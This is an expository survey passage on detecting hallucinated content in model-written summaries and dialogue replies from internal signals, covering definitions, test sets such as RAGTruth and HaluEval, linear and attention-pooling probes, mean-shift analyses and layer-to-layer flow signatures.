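# Detecting hallucinated content in summaries and dialogue from signals inside the language model

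## Unsupported statements in summaries and replies, and what can be read inside a model

A large language model writes text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. When people use such models to summarise documents or hold conversations, the output sometimes contains statements that the document or conversation does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. The usual way to detect them is to compare the finished text with its source, often using a second model. Some researchers instead try to identify unsupported statements from the numbers a model computes internally as it writes or reads.

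### One wrong number in a summary

A good example comes from *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), by CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues. A news article reports that in May the US National Weather Service forecast 13 to 20 named storms, "including seven to 11 hurricanes". In August the agency lowered the forecast to 13 to 19 storms, with six to nine hurricanes. Llama-2-13b, an open model Meta released in 2023, summarised the article and wrote that the forecast called for "13 to 19 named storms including six to 11 hurricanes". The agency, the storm count and the lower hurricane figure match the August forecast, but the 11 is the upper figure from May, so the model seems to have joined the ends of two different ranges.

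The source is the text to which the output should be faithful, which here is the article. In a conversation, the source may be a sentence of background knowledge supplied with the prompt, or the earlier turns. A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source does not support. CH-Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the minimal span of each hallucination, the smallest stretch of text that must change for the output to become faithful. In the hurricane summary, that span is "11", because replacing it with "nine" makes the summary faithful. The annotators' guidelines also cover articles in which a later statement corrects an earlier one, as happens here. A summary that gives only the May storm count counts as hallucinated unless it includes the word "initially".

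An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as the 11 does. An extrinsic one adds something the source neither states nor contradicts. If the summary had also said that the Atlantic hurricane season ends on 30 November, and the article gave no such date, that claim would be extrinsic. The distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which drew it slightly differently, by where the material came from. In that version, intrinsic errors misuse material from the document, and extrinsic errors bring in material from outside it. The 11 is intrinsic by that definition too, since the number occurs in the article.

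The 30 November date is correct, but it would still be a hallucination because the text is judged against its source rather than against the world. *Rome was built in 1776* (Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) calls agreement with the supplied knowledge factual consistency and agreement with the world factual correctness. Even a statement that contradicts its source can be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is the correct year but contradicts the prompt.

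Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as errors. Maynez and colleagues accepted them in summaries because human writers also draw on background knowledge. This exception covered few cases in their data, where over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is stricter. Its test set, also called RAGTruth, counts unsupported details as hallucinations even when they may be true, but tags them so that users can exclude them. The paper's reason is that models often get detailed facts wrong when they work from memory.

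Some terms have also changed meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how "hallucination" went from meaning text without support in the input to meaning fluent falsehoods of any kind. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" in a newer sense, for failures to recall what a model should have learned in training. Because of such changes, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) lists RAGTruth as an intrinsic benchmark, although most of its errors are baseless additions, which are extrinsic in the older usage.

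### What a transformer computes for each token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 40 of them in Llama-2-13b. (Llama-2 splits numbers into digits, but it does no harm here to treat "11" as one token.)

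Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens, with weights that sum to one. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights. The "nine" and the "11" in the article can affect the summary only through attention. The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately.

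Both parts add their result to the vector they receive. Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, write the whole step as

h(next layer) = N(h + o + m)

where h is the token's current vector, o is what attention adds, m is what the feed-forward network adds, and N is a normalisation that keeps the numbers in a stable range. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A 20-token summary passing through 40 layers therefore leaves 800 hidden states behind, before anyone looks separately at what attention and the feed-forward part did.

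After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This produces a score for every possible next token. The model converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. In the example, "nine" and "11" were both candidates after "six to", and the model picked "11".

None of this has to be recorded while the model writes. In these models, a token's hidden states depend only on the text up to and including that token. A researcher can therefore place the finished summary after the article and the prompt, run the model once over the whole text with every token fixed, and get the same hidden states. CH-Wang and colleagues call this forced decoding. It requires the same prompt and preferably the same numerical precision. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) accidentally loaded a model at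 a different precision, and their detector became measurably worse.

Forced decoding also works on text that the model did not write. The generator is the model that wrote the text. An observer is a different model, run on the finished text so that researchers can examine its hidden states. A text-only detector uses the source and the output but neither model's hidden states.

The model chooses "11" using the hidden states at the token before it, while the states at "11" already include the fact that the model wrote "11". This matters for reading the experiments because, as CH-Wang and colleagues point out, a sign of hallucination could appear before the wrong word or only once the model has processed it.

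### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. In its simplest form it computes

P(hallucinated) = σ(w·h + b)

It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight from w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ. Training requires labeled examples. In the hurricane summary, the token "11" would be labeled 1 and the other tokens 0. Training adjusts w and b to make the outputs match the labels as closely as possible across thousands of such texts.

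Rathmayr and colleagues keep their probe linear because a bigger classifier might itself compute whether the summary matches the article, and its success would then reveal little about the hidden states. Even a linear probe can rely on something that merely accompanies hallucination in the training data, which is why the choice of test data matters so much.

A detector often has to judge whether a whole summary contains any hallucination, so it must combine information from many tokens into one prediction. This is called pooling. The detector can average the hidden states over all tokens, take the highest token score, or learn which tokens to weight more heavily.

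### Two ways to score a detector

Most detectors output a score, with a higher score indicating that a hallucination is more likely, and most papers report AUROC, F1 or both. For example, a detector might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two summaries that contain hallucinations, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that are faithful.

AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated output scores above a random faithful one. The detector orders five of the six such pairs here correctly (in the sixth, the hallucinated output scores 0.4 and the faithful one 0.6), so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how many of the outputs are hallucinated.

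F1 needs a threshold. Suppose the detector flags every summary that scores above 0.5. It flags two summaries, one of them correctly, so its precision (the share of flags that are right) is 1/2. It catches one of the two hallucinated summaries, so its recall is also 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises precision to 2/3, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.8, with no change to the detector itself.

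The base rate, the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, moves F1 too. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, which gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the data of CH-Wang and colleagues, 70% of the dialogue replies and 28% of the summaries are hallucinated, so this useless detector would score 0.82 on the replies and 0.44 on the summaries. They also report a similar baseline that flags outputs at random, with whatever frequency works best. It scores 0.79 on the replies and 0.43 on the summaries.

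This can make the worse of two results look better. When CH-Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge the same outputs from the text alone, it reached an F1 of 0.74 on the dialogue replies and 0.63 on the summaries, but only the score on the summaries beat the coin, by a wide margin. Low base rates have the opposite effect. The best single probe of Rathmayr and colleagues has an F1 of 0.76 on a test set where 35% of responses are hallucinated. Its F1 falls to about 0.40 on the responses of two generators that hallucinate about 10% of the time, where flagging every response would score only 0.18.

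### What the test sets contain

Some test sets contain organic hallucinations, which a model produced while writing freely, and others contain synthetic ones, which people or programs made by editing a text or its source. Most of the evidence on summaries and dialogue comes from four collections.

CNN/DailyMail is a collection of news articles and the short, human-written summaries published with them. According to *Get To The Point* (2017), the articles average 781 tokens and the summaries 56. The collection has no hallucination labels, so researchers have models write new summaries of the articles and then label those. CH-Wang and colleagues collected 4,684 summaries from Llama-2-13b. Three annotators marked each summary, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it. By this measure 28% of the summaries contained errors, though agreement between annotators was only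 moderate. In *Lookback Lens* (2024), Chuang, Qiu and colleagues used 1,000 summaries from the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4o labelled them, after agreeing with human judgement on 97% of 70 test examples. About half of these summaries contained errors. Two papers that report results on CNN/DailyMail can therefore differ considerably in the summaries they use, how those are labelled, and how many contain errors.

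Conv-FEVER is a dialogue collection that Santhanam and colleagues built from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one person replies with the help of a sentence from Wikipedia. They treated the 68,957 human replies as consistent with that sentence and made inconsistent examples automatically by pairing replies with the wrong conversation or knowledge, inserting or removing "not", and swapping names and dates. CH-Wang and colleagues used the same conversations but had Llama-2-13b write 924 new replies, which their annotators labelled by hand. In one, the model wrote that a "turkey" in bowling is four strikes in a row, when it is three according to the knowledge sentence. The 70% base rate comes from these 924 replies, and it is probably higher partly because a reply that expresses only an opinion and uses none of the supplied knowledge counts as entirely hallucinated. Santhanam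 and colleagues would have set such a reply aside as unverifiable.

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger, mostly synthetic dataset. For question answering, dialogue and summarization, the researchers gave ChatGPT a source and a correct output and told it to write a plausible wrong version. ChatGPT wrote two and chose the more convincing one. This produced 10,000 hallucinated items per task, which users compare with the correct originals, so the base rate is 50%. In the dialogue part, 8,330 of the 10,000 errors replace a name with a very similar one, such as Steven Spielberg for Christopher Nolan as director of *The Dark Knight*. The summarization part uses CNN/DailyMail articles and has a more even mix of errors, with 3,824 contradictions, 3,562 fabrications and 2,614 statements that are true but do not follow from the article. Human annotators labelled only a separate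 set of 5,000 ChatGPT answers to general questions. In the dialogue and summarization parts, the label records only which version ChatGPT wrote as the wrong one, and critics argue that detectors can exploit this. Some studies use only the prompts. Jeong and colleagues, for example, had five models write new answers to them and used ChatGPT to label the answers.

RAGTruth is the main organic collection. It is named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches relevant passages and a model answers from them. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2). The resulting 17,790 responses answer everyday questions, describe businesses from structured data or summarize news, and none are dialogue. Two annotators marked the hallucinated spans in each response and classified each span as a conflict with the source or a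 baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, and a third review settled the larger differences. Hallucination rates vary widely between models. Of the 943 summaries each model wrote, 54 from GPT-3.5 contain errors, compared with 617 from Mistral-7B. All six models date from 2023, so the errors come from an older generation of models.

| Outputs | Base rate | F1 from flagging everything |
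|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries of CH-Wang and colleagues | 28% | 0.44 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries of Chuang and colleagues | 50% | 0.67 |
| Conv-FEVER replies of CH-Wang and colleagues | 70% | 0.82 |
| HaluEval, summarization and dialogue | 50% | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth, test portion | 35% | 0.52 |

### Where the signal might lie

CH-Wang and colleagues hold that a probe can detect hallucination from the hidden states at a single layer. Jeong and colleagues look for signs of hallucination in how far and in what direction a token's hidden state shifts from one layer to the next. Chuang and colleagues look at how much the model relied on its source, which they measure by comparing its attention to the source with its attention to its own new words. Hussain and Kantarcioglu are sceptical of much of this work, and argue that the way researchers built the popular test sets explains a large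 part of the reported success.

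## The view that hidden states carry a readable sign of hallucination

The simplest claim about internal signals is that a model's hidden states differ between text the source supports and text it does not support, and that a small probe can detect the difference. CH-Wang and colleagues tested this early and unusually thoroughly in the study behind the hurricane example, first posted in December 2023. They probed Llama-2-13b, which is now an old model, but they compared real errors with manufactured ones and tested probes on tasks other than the ones they were trained on. Their results explain much of the later disagreement.

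### Real errors and manufactured errors

Besides news summaries and dialogue replies, CH-Wang and colleagues used restaurant descriptions, where the model turns a short list of attributes into a sentence or two. In one case the list contained only a name, The Wrestlers, and a high price range. Llama-2-13b added two extrinsic hallucinations: that the restaurant was by the riverside and that it was near another one called Raja Indian Cuisine.

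To collect organic errors, the researchers had the model choose at random between its two most likely tokens at each step. They also adjusted the number of worked examples in the prompt (none for summaries, two for dialogue, nine for restaurants) until the outputs contained a reasonable mix of faithful and hallucinated text. The hallucination rates therefore depend partly on these choices. Of the 4,998 restaurant descriptions, 54% contain a hallucination.

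The researchers obtained the synthetic errors in two ways. For summaries, they used BUMP, an existing collection of human-written summaries that people had edited to make them wrong. For dialogue and restaurants, they kept the human-written response and changed the source instead. For example, one reply calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and the altered knowledge sentence describes him as one of the least well-known.

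After a pilot round of annotation, the researchers checked the work and revised the guidelines. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among several raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for whether an output contained any hallucination was 0.39 for summaries, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. Annotators who agreed that something was wrong often marked different words. In one restaurant description, one annotator marked "high rated" and another marked only "high". With labels this uncertain, even an excellent detector would score well below perfect.

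### Three kinds of probe

CH-Wang and colleagues trained two probes per layer, one on the attention states and one on the feed-forward states, for a total of 80 in a 40-layer model. Their linear probe is the σ(w·h + b) described earlier, applied to one token at a time.

The attention-pooling probe also uses the hidden states of the earlier tokens in the response. It first mixes them into a single vector and then classifies the mixture:

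P(token i hallucinated) = σ(w·h̄ᵢ), where h̄ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

αᵢⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

Both sums run over the response tokens up to and including token i. The vector q is learned in training, and the product q·hⱼ determines the weight of token j. The exponentials keep the weights positive, and the division makes them add up to one. At the "11" in the hurricane summary, this probe can also use the states at "six" and "to". The researchers also trained a version that pools over every token and outputs one probability for the whole response.

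The ensemble probe combines the 80 finished probes. It multiplies each one's output by a learned weight β, adds the results and applies the logistic function again:

P(hallucinated) = σ(Σ β · p)

The data was split into 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings, and 20% for testing. The dialogue test set had only about 185 replies.

Scoring the marked spans required a new measure, because a detector scored on exact matches would lose points for disagreements that human annotators also have. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) measured this kind of disagreement on a different collection by scoring each annotator's spans against the majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.288 when boundaries had to match exactly and 0.653 when overlapping characters received credit.

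CH-Wang and colleagues also gave partial credit. Their recall is the average share of each annotated span that the probe flagged, and their precision is the average share of each flagged span that the annotators had marked. If a probe flags "six to 11 hurricanes" where the annotated span is "11", it covers the whole annotated span, so recall is 1. Only one of the four flagged words is in that span, so precision is 1/4, and F1 is 0.4.

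### How well the probes did

In the results below, the tuned coin is the random baseline described earlier. The expert is a professional annotator, not one of the original three, who studied the training labels and practised with feedback before judging the test set. Token probability is the average log-probability that Llama-2-13b assigned to the words it generated, and computing it requires no probe.

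| F1 | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response: tuned coin | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Whole response: token probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Whole response: expert human | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Whole response: best probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Spans: tuned coin | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Spans: expert human | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Spans: best single-layer linear probe | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
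| Spans: best probe | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The results on summaries support the view best. On them, the probe scored 0.32 above a coin flip and beat every text-only method the researchers tried. The closest was SummaC, which scored 0.68 by testing whether the article entails the sentences of the summary. The probe also beat the expert, but that result is harder to interpret. The test treats the majority opinion of three annotators as correct, so the probe predicted their majority better than a fourth person did. The expert had to check every claim against a long article, and may sometimes have been right where the majority was wrong.

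Token probability did surprisingly well on summaries, scoring 0.64, so some of what a probe detects on that task may be the model's uncertainty about its words. On the other two tasks, token probability was barely better than random guessing, while the probes reached 0.94 and 0.90. In those cases, hidden states must contain useful information that the average token probability does not capture.

The 0.94 on dialogue is the highest score in the table, but flagging every reply already scores 0.82. Opinion-only replies, which the annotators marked in full, are also easy because a probe can classify them correctly by recognising small talk, without comparing the reply with the knowledge sentence. These fully marked replies probably also explain why a coin scores 0.75 on dialogue spans. The best probe scores only 0.06 higher there and falls short of the expert. Still, base rates alone cannot explain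 the response-level result, because the probe covers about 70% of the distance between the coin and a perfect score.

### Where in the model the sign appears

Probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4 of 40 and generally kept improving until between layers 10 and 20. Performance then declined, though on summaries it rose again from layer 30 and peaked near the last layer. Feed-forward states worked slightly better than attention states. Combining all the layers added only one or two points of F1 over the best single layer, which was not statistically significant. The researchers therefore had no evidence that different layers register different kinds of error.

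Extrinsic errors were easier to detect than intrinsic ones at every layer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that an extrinsic error reflects a failure to find the needed information in the source, whereas an intrinsic error may come from misunderstanding the source. Their layer-by-layer comparison uses the edited BUMP summaries, so it is weaker evidence about errors that a model makes on its own. If the pattern also holds for those errors, the "11" in the hurricane summary, which is an intrinsic error, would be harder to detect than an extrinsic one.

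### Probes trained on one kind of error and tested on another

CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on organic errors and tested them on synthetic ones, and also did the reverse. The last two rows follow from the base rates and are not from their study.

| Response-level F1 | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on organic, tested on organic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Trained on synthetic, tested on organic | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
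| Trained on organic, tested on synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Trained on synthetic, tested on synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Flagging everything, organic test | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Flagging everything, synthetic test | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on manufactured errors detects them better than real ones in every column. On real errors in dialogue and restaurant descriptions, it does only about as well as flagging everything. This is the study's most discouraging result for anyone hoping to avoid the cost of human annotation.

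The F1 of 0.17 on summaries stands out. Half the summaries in the test set were hallucinated, so a score that low means the probe caught only about a tenth of the edited ones. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that BUMP's editors and their own annotators defined errors differently. Human authorship cannot fully explain the low score, since people also wrote the synthetic dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions, on which the organic probes scored 0.90 and 0.94. The way the errors were made may matter more, because the summaries are the only texts of the three that someone altered directly.

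Using F1 could also exaggerate the collapse. A probe trained on summaries with a 28% hallucination rate may give low scores to all unfamiliar text. F1 would then fall even if hallucinated summaries still scored higher than faithful ones. AUROC would show whether they did, but the study reports only F1.

Probes tested on tasks they weren't trained on gave similar results. On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on summaries scored 0.06 and one trained on dialogue scored 0.71, the same as the coin baseline. On dialogue, probes trained on the other two tasks scored between 0.81 and 0.84, which is again what flagging everything would score.

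Probes transferred better to summaries than the researchers' overall verdict of poor transfer suggests. Those trained on dialogue and restaurant data scored 0.67 and 0.65 on summaries, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained on the same amount of summary data and far above the 0.43 of random guessing. They may be detecting only the model's uncertainty, since token probability alone scores 0.64 on the same task.

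CH-Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Each probe may have fitted quirks of its own task, in which case training on many tasks at once might bring out a common sign. Or there may be no common sign. More recently, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reported that, in experiments on RAGTruth, linear probes often matched or beat more complex detectors built on internal states, but both kinds were close to random outside their training data.

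### Hallucination as a mean shift

In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) studied what probes might be detecting when they work within a task. They used questions that each came with one correct and one wrong answer, and recorded the last hidden state after the question alone and again after each answer. Correct answers moved that state further than wrong ones did, and the difference grew when the prompt included a relevant passage from Wikipedia.

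Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, use the same kind of paired data to describe the geometry. At a given layer, let μ₀ be the average hidden state for correct answers and μ₁ the average for hallucinated ones. Each set of hidden states forms a cloud of points in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, and

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

is the arrow from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. In a pure mean shift, the two clouds have the same size and shape and differ only in position.

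The clouds come close to this. On one dataset, their spreads along their 20 widest directions correlate at 0.96 or more. Along δ, the centres lie about 1.5 standard deviations apart on average, although δ accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states. When two bell curves of equal width lie d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 1.52 this gives 0.86, and the measured AUROC from δ alone is 0.834.

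**The removal test.** Lee and colleagues then took δ out. With δ̂ for the same arrow scaled to length one, the operation on each hidden state is

h′ = h − (h·δ̂)δ̂

Classifiers trained on what remained had an AUROC of 0.499, which is no better than chance. The authors present this as direct evidence that the signal is a mean shift.

The failure of linear probes after δ is removed is weaker evidence than it seems. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that when two classes have the same average, no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess, as measured by the kind of loss that logistic regression minimises. Removing δ makes the two averages equal by construction, so linear probes were bound to fail afterwards, whatever distinguishes hallucinated answers from correct ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already connected the theorem to difference-in-means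 directions for two classes. Any signal a linear probe can use must involve a difference in means, so the claim in the title of the paper reporting this failure is weaker than it appears.

The test also does not show that all the useful information lies along δ. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first varies by several points with the topic of the conversation and is higher by 1 for hallucinated answers. The second varies with the topic in exactly the same way and contains no other information. The first number alone is a poor detector and the second is useless, but subtracting the second from the first detects hallucination perfectly. Here δ points along the first number only, so removing δ leaves no sign of hallucination, even though a good detector needs both numbers.

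**The 73%.** Something similar happens in real hidden states. The direction δ alone gives an AUROC of 0.834, while logistic regression on all the dimensions gives 0.952. The textbook way to cancel shared noise is linear discriminant analysis, which replaces δ with

w = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of numbers varies together within a class. For 4,000 dimensions it has about eight million distinct entries, and the three datasets supply between 4,135 and 20,000 examples each. The raw estimate is therefore very noisy. A standard remedy called shrinkage pulls it towards a simpler matrix, and with shrinkage the AUROC rises to 0.920. The 73% is the share of the gap that this closes:

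(0.920 − 0.834) / (0.952 − 0.834) = 0.73

A method that assumes the classes differ only in their averages closes 73% of the gap between the crude detector and the best one, which does not mean that it captures 73% of the hallucination signal. The authors suggest that the remaining 0.032 reflects departures from a bell shape, or that their logistic regression in effect selects features.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also beat the more complicated designs that Lee and colleagues tried. Of their twelve designs, eleven can be scored within a single dataset, and the best of these reached 0.890. But the researchers built or adapted the designs themselves to test particular geometric ideas, and at least one seems to perform worse than it should. It received the hidden states of three layers, including the middle one, and scored 0.870, although the middle layer alone gives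 0.941.

It is more convincing that a small neural network trained on the same hidden states as the logistic regression scored within 0.002 of it in all nine combinations of model and dataset. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) likewise reports differences of at most 0.01 across twelve combinations, mostly with other test data. In both studies, the best layers were around the middle of the network or somewhat later. The information is also spread widely within a layer. Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.840 using 100 of the roughly 4,000 numbers, chosen at random.

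### What paired examples can and cannot establish

The 0.952 in the mean-shift study is an average over three datasets, none of which contains summaries. TruthfulQA has general-knowledge questions and no source, so its wrong answers are false statements about the world. The other two, FaithDial and the dialogue part of HaluEval, are dialogue collections.

The paired design prevents a probe from succeeding by learning which questions are hard, because both answers follow the same prompt. Length is little help either, with an AUROC of at most 0.61. Lee and colleagues also found some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. When they shifted a model's hidden states forwards and backwards along it by different amounts, accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions varied over a range of 0.058, while random directions produced no trend. They tried this on only one model and one dataset.

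The drawback is that the probed model only read the two answers and wrote neither. Aiersilan points out that this makes some comparisons meaningless. Methods that sample new answers from the model and measure how much they vary scored near 0.5 in that study, because their measurements don't depend on the answer being tested.

Lee and colleagues tested in a pilot whether their direction works on answers that a model writes itself, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 817 TruthfulQA examples. The best layer gave an AUROC of 0.943 within the paired data, but the paired direction gave 0.477 on the model's own answers, slightly worse than guessing. The mean-shift direction for the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the paired one, with a cosine of −0.095. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar but milder effect, in which a probe trained on data not specific to a model was less effective at detecting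 that model's hallucinations.

The 0.952 therefore doesn't indicate how well a probe would monitor a model in use. A model's own errors may still leave a trace in its hidden states. The pilot tested only whether a direction learned from supplied answers transfers, and the organic results of CH-Wang and colleagues show that probes can work when they are trained on a model's own errors.

The direction also changes between datasets, with an average cosine of about 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The two dialogue collections are the least alike, at about 0.09. When Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories, the cosine was 0.85. They conclude that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves also share the same authors and way of writing wrong answers, so δ may partly reflect how each dataset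 was made. Probes adapted to a new dataset using 500 labelled examples had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset from the start.

### Evidence from text that models wrote

More recent studies of organic text report mixed results. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for simple probes. The researchers had models write long factual answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date and citation as supported or not. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. However, the labels reflect whether a claim is true in the world, not whether it is faithful to a source text.

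RAGTruth tests whether text is faithful to a source. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) trained an attention-pooling probe on RAGTruth's summaries, using hidden states from Qwen3-4B, which had not written them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.828, well above chance on real errors. When they fine-tuned the same small model to judge the text directly, it reached 0.918. The hidden states contained a usable sign of hallucination, but with thousands of labelled examples available, fine-tuning the model worked better than probing it.

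*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. Its linear probes on Mistral-7B's hidden states reached an AUROC of only 0.543 to 0.574 on RAGTruth responses that Mistral itself had written. A method that used no hidden states reached 0.770 to 0.833 on the same responses.

Overfitting could account for part of this. The probes used 16,384 numbers from four evenly spaced layers, and Mistral wrote only a sixth of the RAGTruth responses. Rathmayr and colleagues found that their own probes memorised the training data unless they limited the number of free parameters. Without a limit, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. The limit reduced the difference to about 0.01. Nobody has yet shown that the same correction would fix the Mistral probes.

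## The view that movement from layer to layer carries the sign

Some researchers measure how a model's hidden state changes from layer to layer instead of probing the thousands of numbers in the state itself, which can reduce those numbers to a handful. They expect the changes to show how the model settled on a word, and a word without support in the source to show a different pattern of changes. In February 2026, Jeong and colleagues published one of the most elaborate versions of this idea, calling their measurements flow signatures.

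### Tracking the contest between candidate words

The method starts from the update h(next layer) = N(h + o + m). The normalisation N can include an offset β, which the model learned for that layer and adds to every token alike. The researchers subtract it,

h̃ = h − β

so that a shift shared by all tokens doesn't look like movement. For four of the five models they tested (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2), this step changes nothing, because the normalisation in those models has no learned offset.

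The method then picks out the directions that matter for choosing a word. Jeong and colleagues apply the model's final scoring matrix, which has one row w per token, at every layer instead of only after the last, to get provisional scores. At each position, they take the top candidate ŷ and its 32 closest rivals, and subtract each rival's row from the top candidate's:

a = w(ŷ) − w(rival)

The product a·h is the top candidate's lead over that rival. In the hurricane summary, movement along w(11) − w(nine) at the token before the wrong figure changes the lead of "11" over "nine".

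These directions change with depth, so the researchers divide the layers into overlapping windows, each eight layers long and starting four layers after the previous one. They scale the directions in a window to length one and use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main axes of a set of vectors, to extract 16 perpendicular axes. The axes become the columns of a matrix U, and the token's position in the smaller space is

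p = Uᵀh̃

which has 16 numbers in place of several thousand.

When a token passes from one window to the next, the axes change, and its old coordinates have to be converted before anyone can compare them with the new ones. The conversion uses the dot products between the new axes and the old:

U(next)ᵀU = PΣQᵀ, and R = PQᵀ

The first equation is another singular value decomposition. Leaving out Σ gives R, the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two sets of axes. R changes nothing within a window.

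Three measurements follow:

- Step length: s = ‖p(next) − Rp‖
- Turning angle: θ = the angle between p(next) and Rp
- Subspace drift: d = ‖U(next)U(next)ᵀ − UUᵀ‖

Drift compares the subspaces spanned by the axes of two windows. It is 0 when the subspaces are the same and 1 when some direction in one is perpendicular to everything in the other. The detector receives a version of drift for each token, which measures how much of that token's state the change of subspace affects.

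### One step and one turn in two dimensions

Suppose the subspace has only two axes. The token before "11" is at (3, 4) in one layer and at (5, 0) in the next, within the same window. The step is (2, −4), with length √(4 + 16) ≈ 4.47. Both positions are 5 units from the origin, so the cosine of the angle between them is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.6, and the turn is about 53 degrees.

Now suppose the second layer belongs to a new window. Its axes span the same plane, but its first axis is the old second axis, and its second axis is the old first axis reversed. The token ends up in the same place as before, but its coordinates are now (0, −5). Subtracting (3, 4) directly would give a step of 9.49 and a turn of 143 degrees, although nothing in the model is different. R converts the old position to (4, −3). The step is then (−4, −2), which has the same length as before, 4.47. The turn is also still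 53 degrees, and the drift is 0.

Such changes of axes are common. Rotating the 16 axes within their subspace leaves the subspace unchanged, and the software may reverse an axis or mix two that matter about equally. A detector trained on measurements that depended on the axes would partly learn arbitrary results of how the software computed them.

Jeong and colleagues prove that step length, turning angle and drift don't depend on this choice. If a rotation Q replaces U with UQ in each window, the position p becomes Qᵀp and R becomes Q(next)ᵀRQ. The difference p(next) − Rp therefore becomes Q(next)ᵀ(p(next) − Rp), which is the same vector in rotated axes, so its length is unchanged. Angles are unchanged for the same reason.

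The proof does not cover one measurement, the centred step, which is a token's movement minus the median movement of all tokens at that layer. The researchers compute the median one coordinate at a time, so the result depends on the axes. They acknowledge this in the appendix, but in the main text they describe all the detector's inputs as independent of the axes.

### How well the flow signatures detect hallucinations

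The detector, which the researchers call a validator, receives eight numbers for each token at each layer. Four are step length, centred step length, turning angle and drift. The other four are the sizes of the attention and feed-forward contributions inside the subspace, the size of their combined effect after normalisation, and the error of a simple linear approximation to that effect. The validator is a recurrent network, so it processes these sets of numbers in sequence and keeps a running memory. It scores each set, then combines the scores into a single probability using their maximum or a smooth approximation to it.

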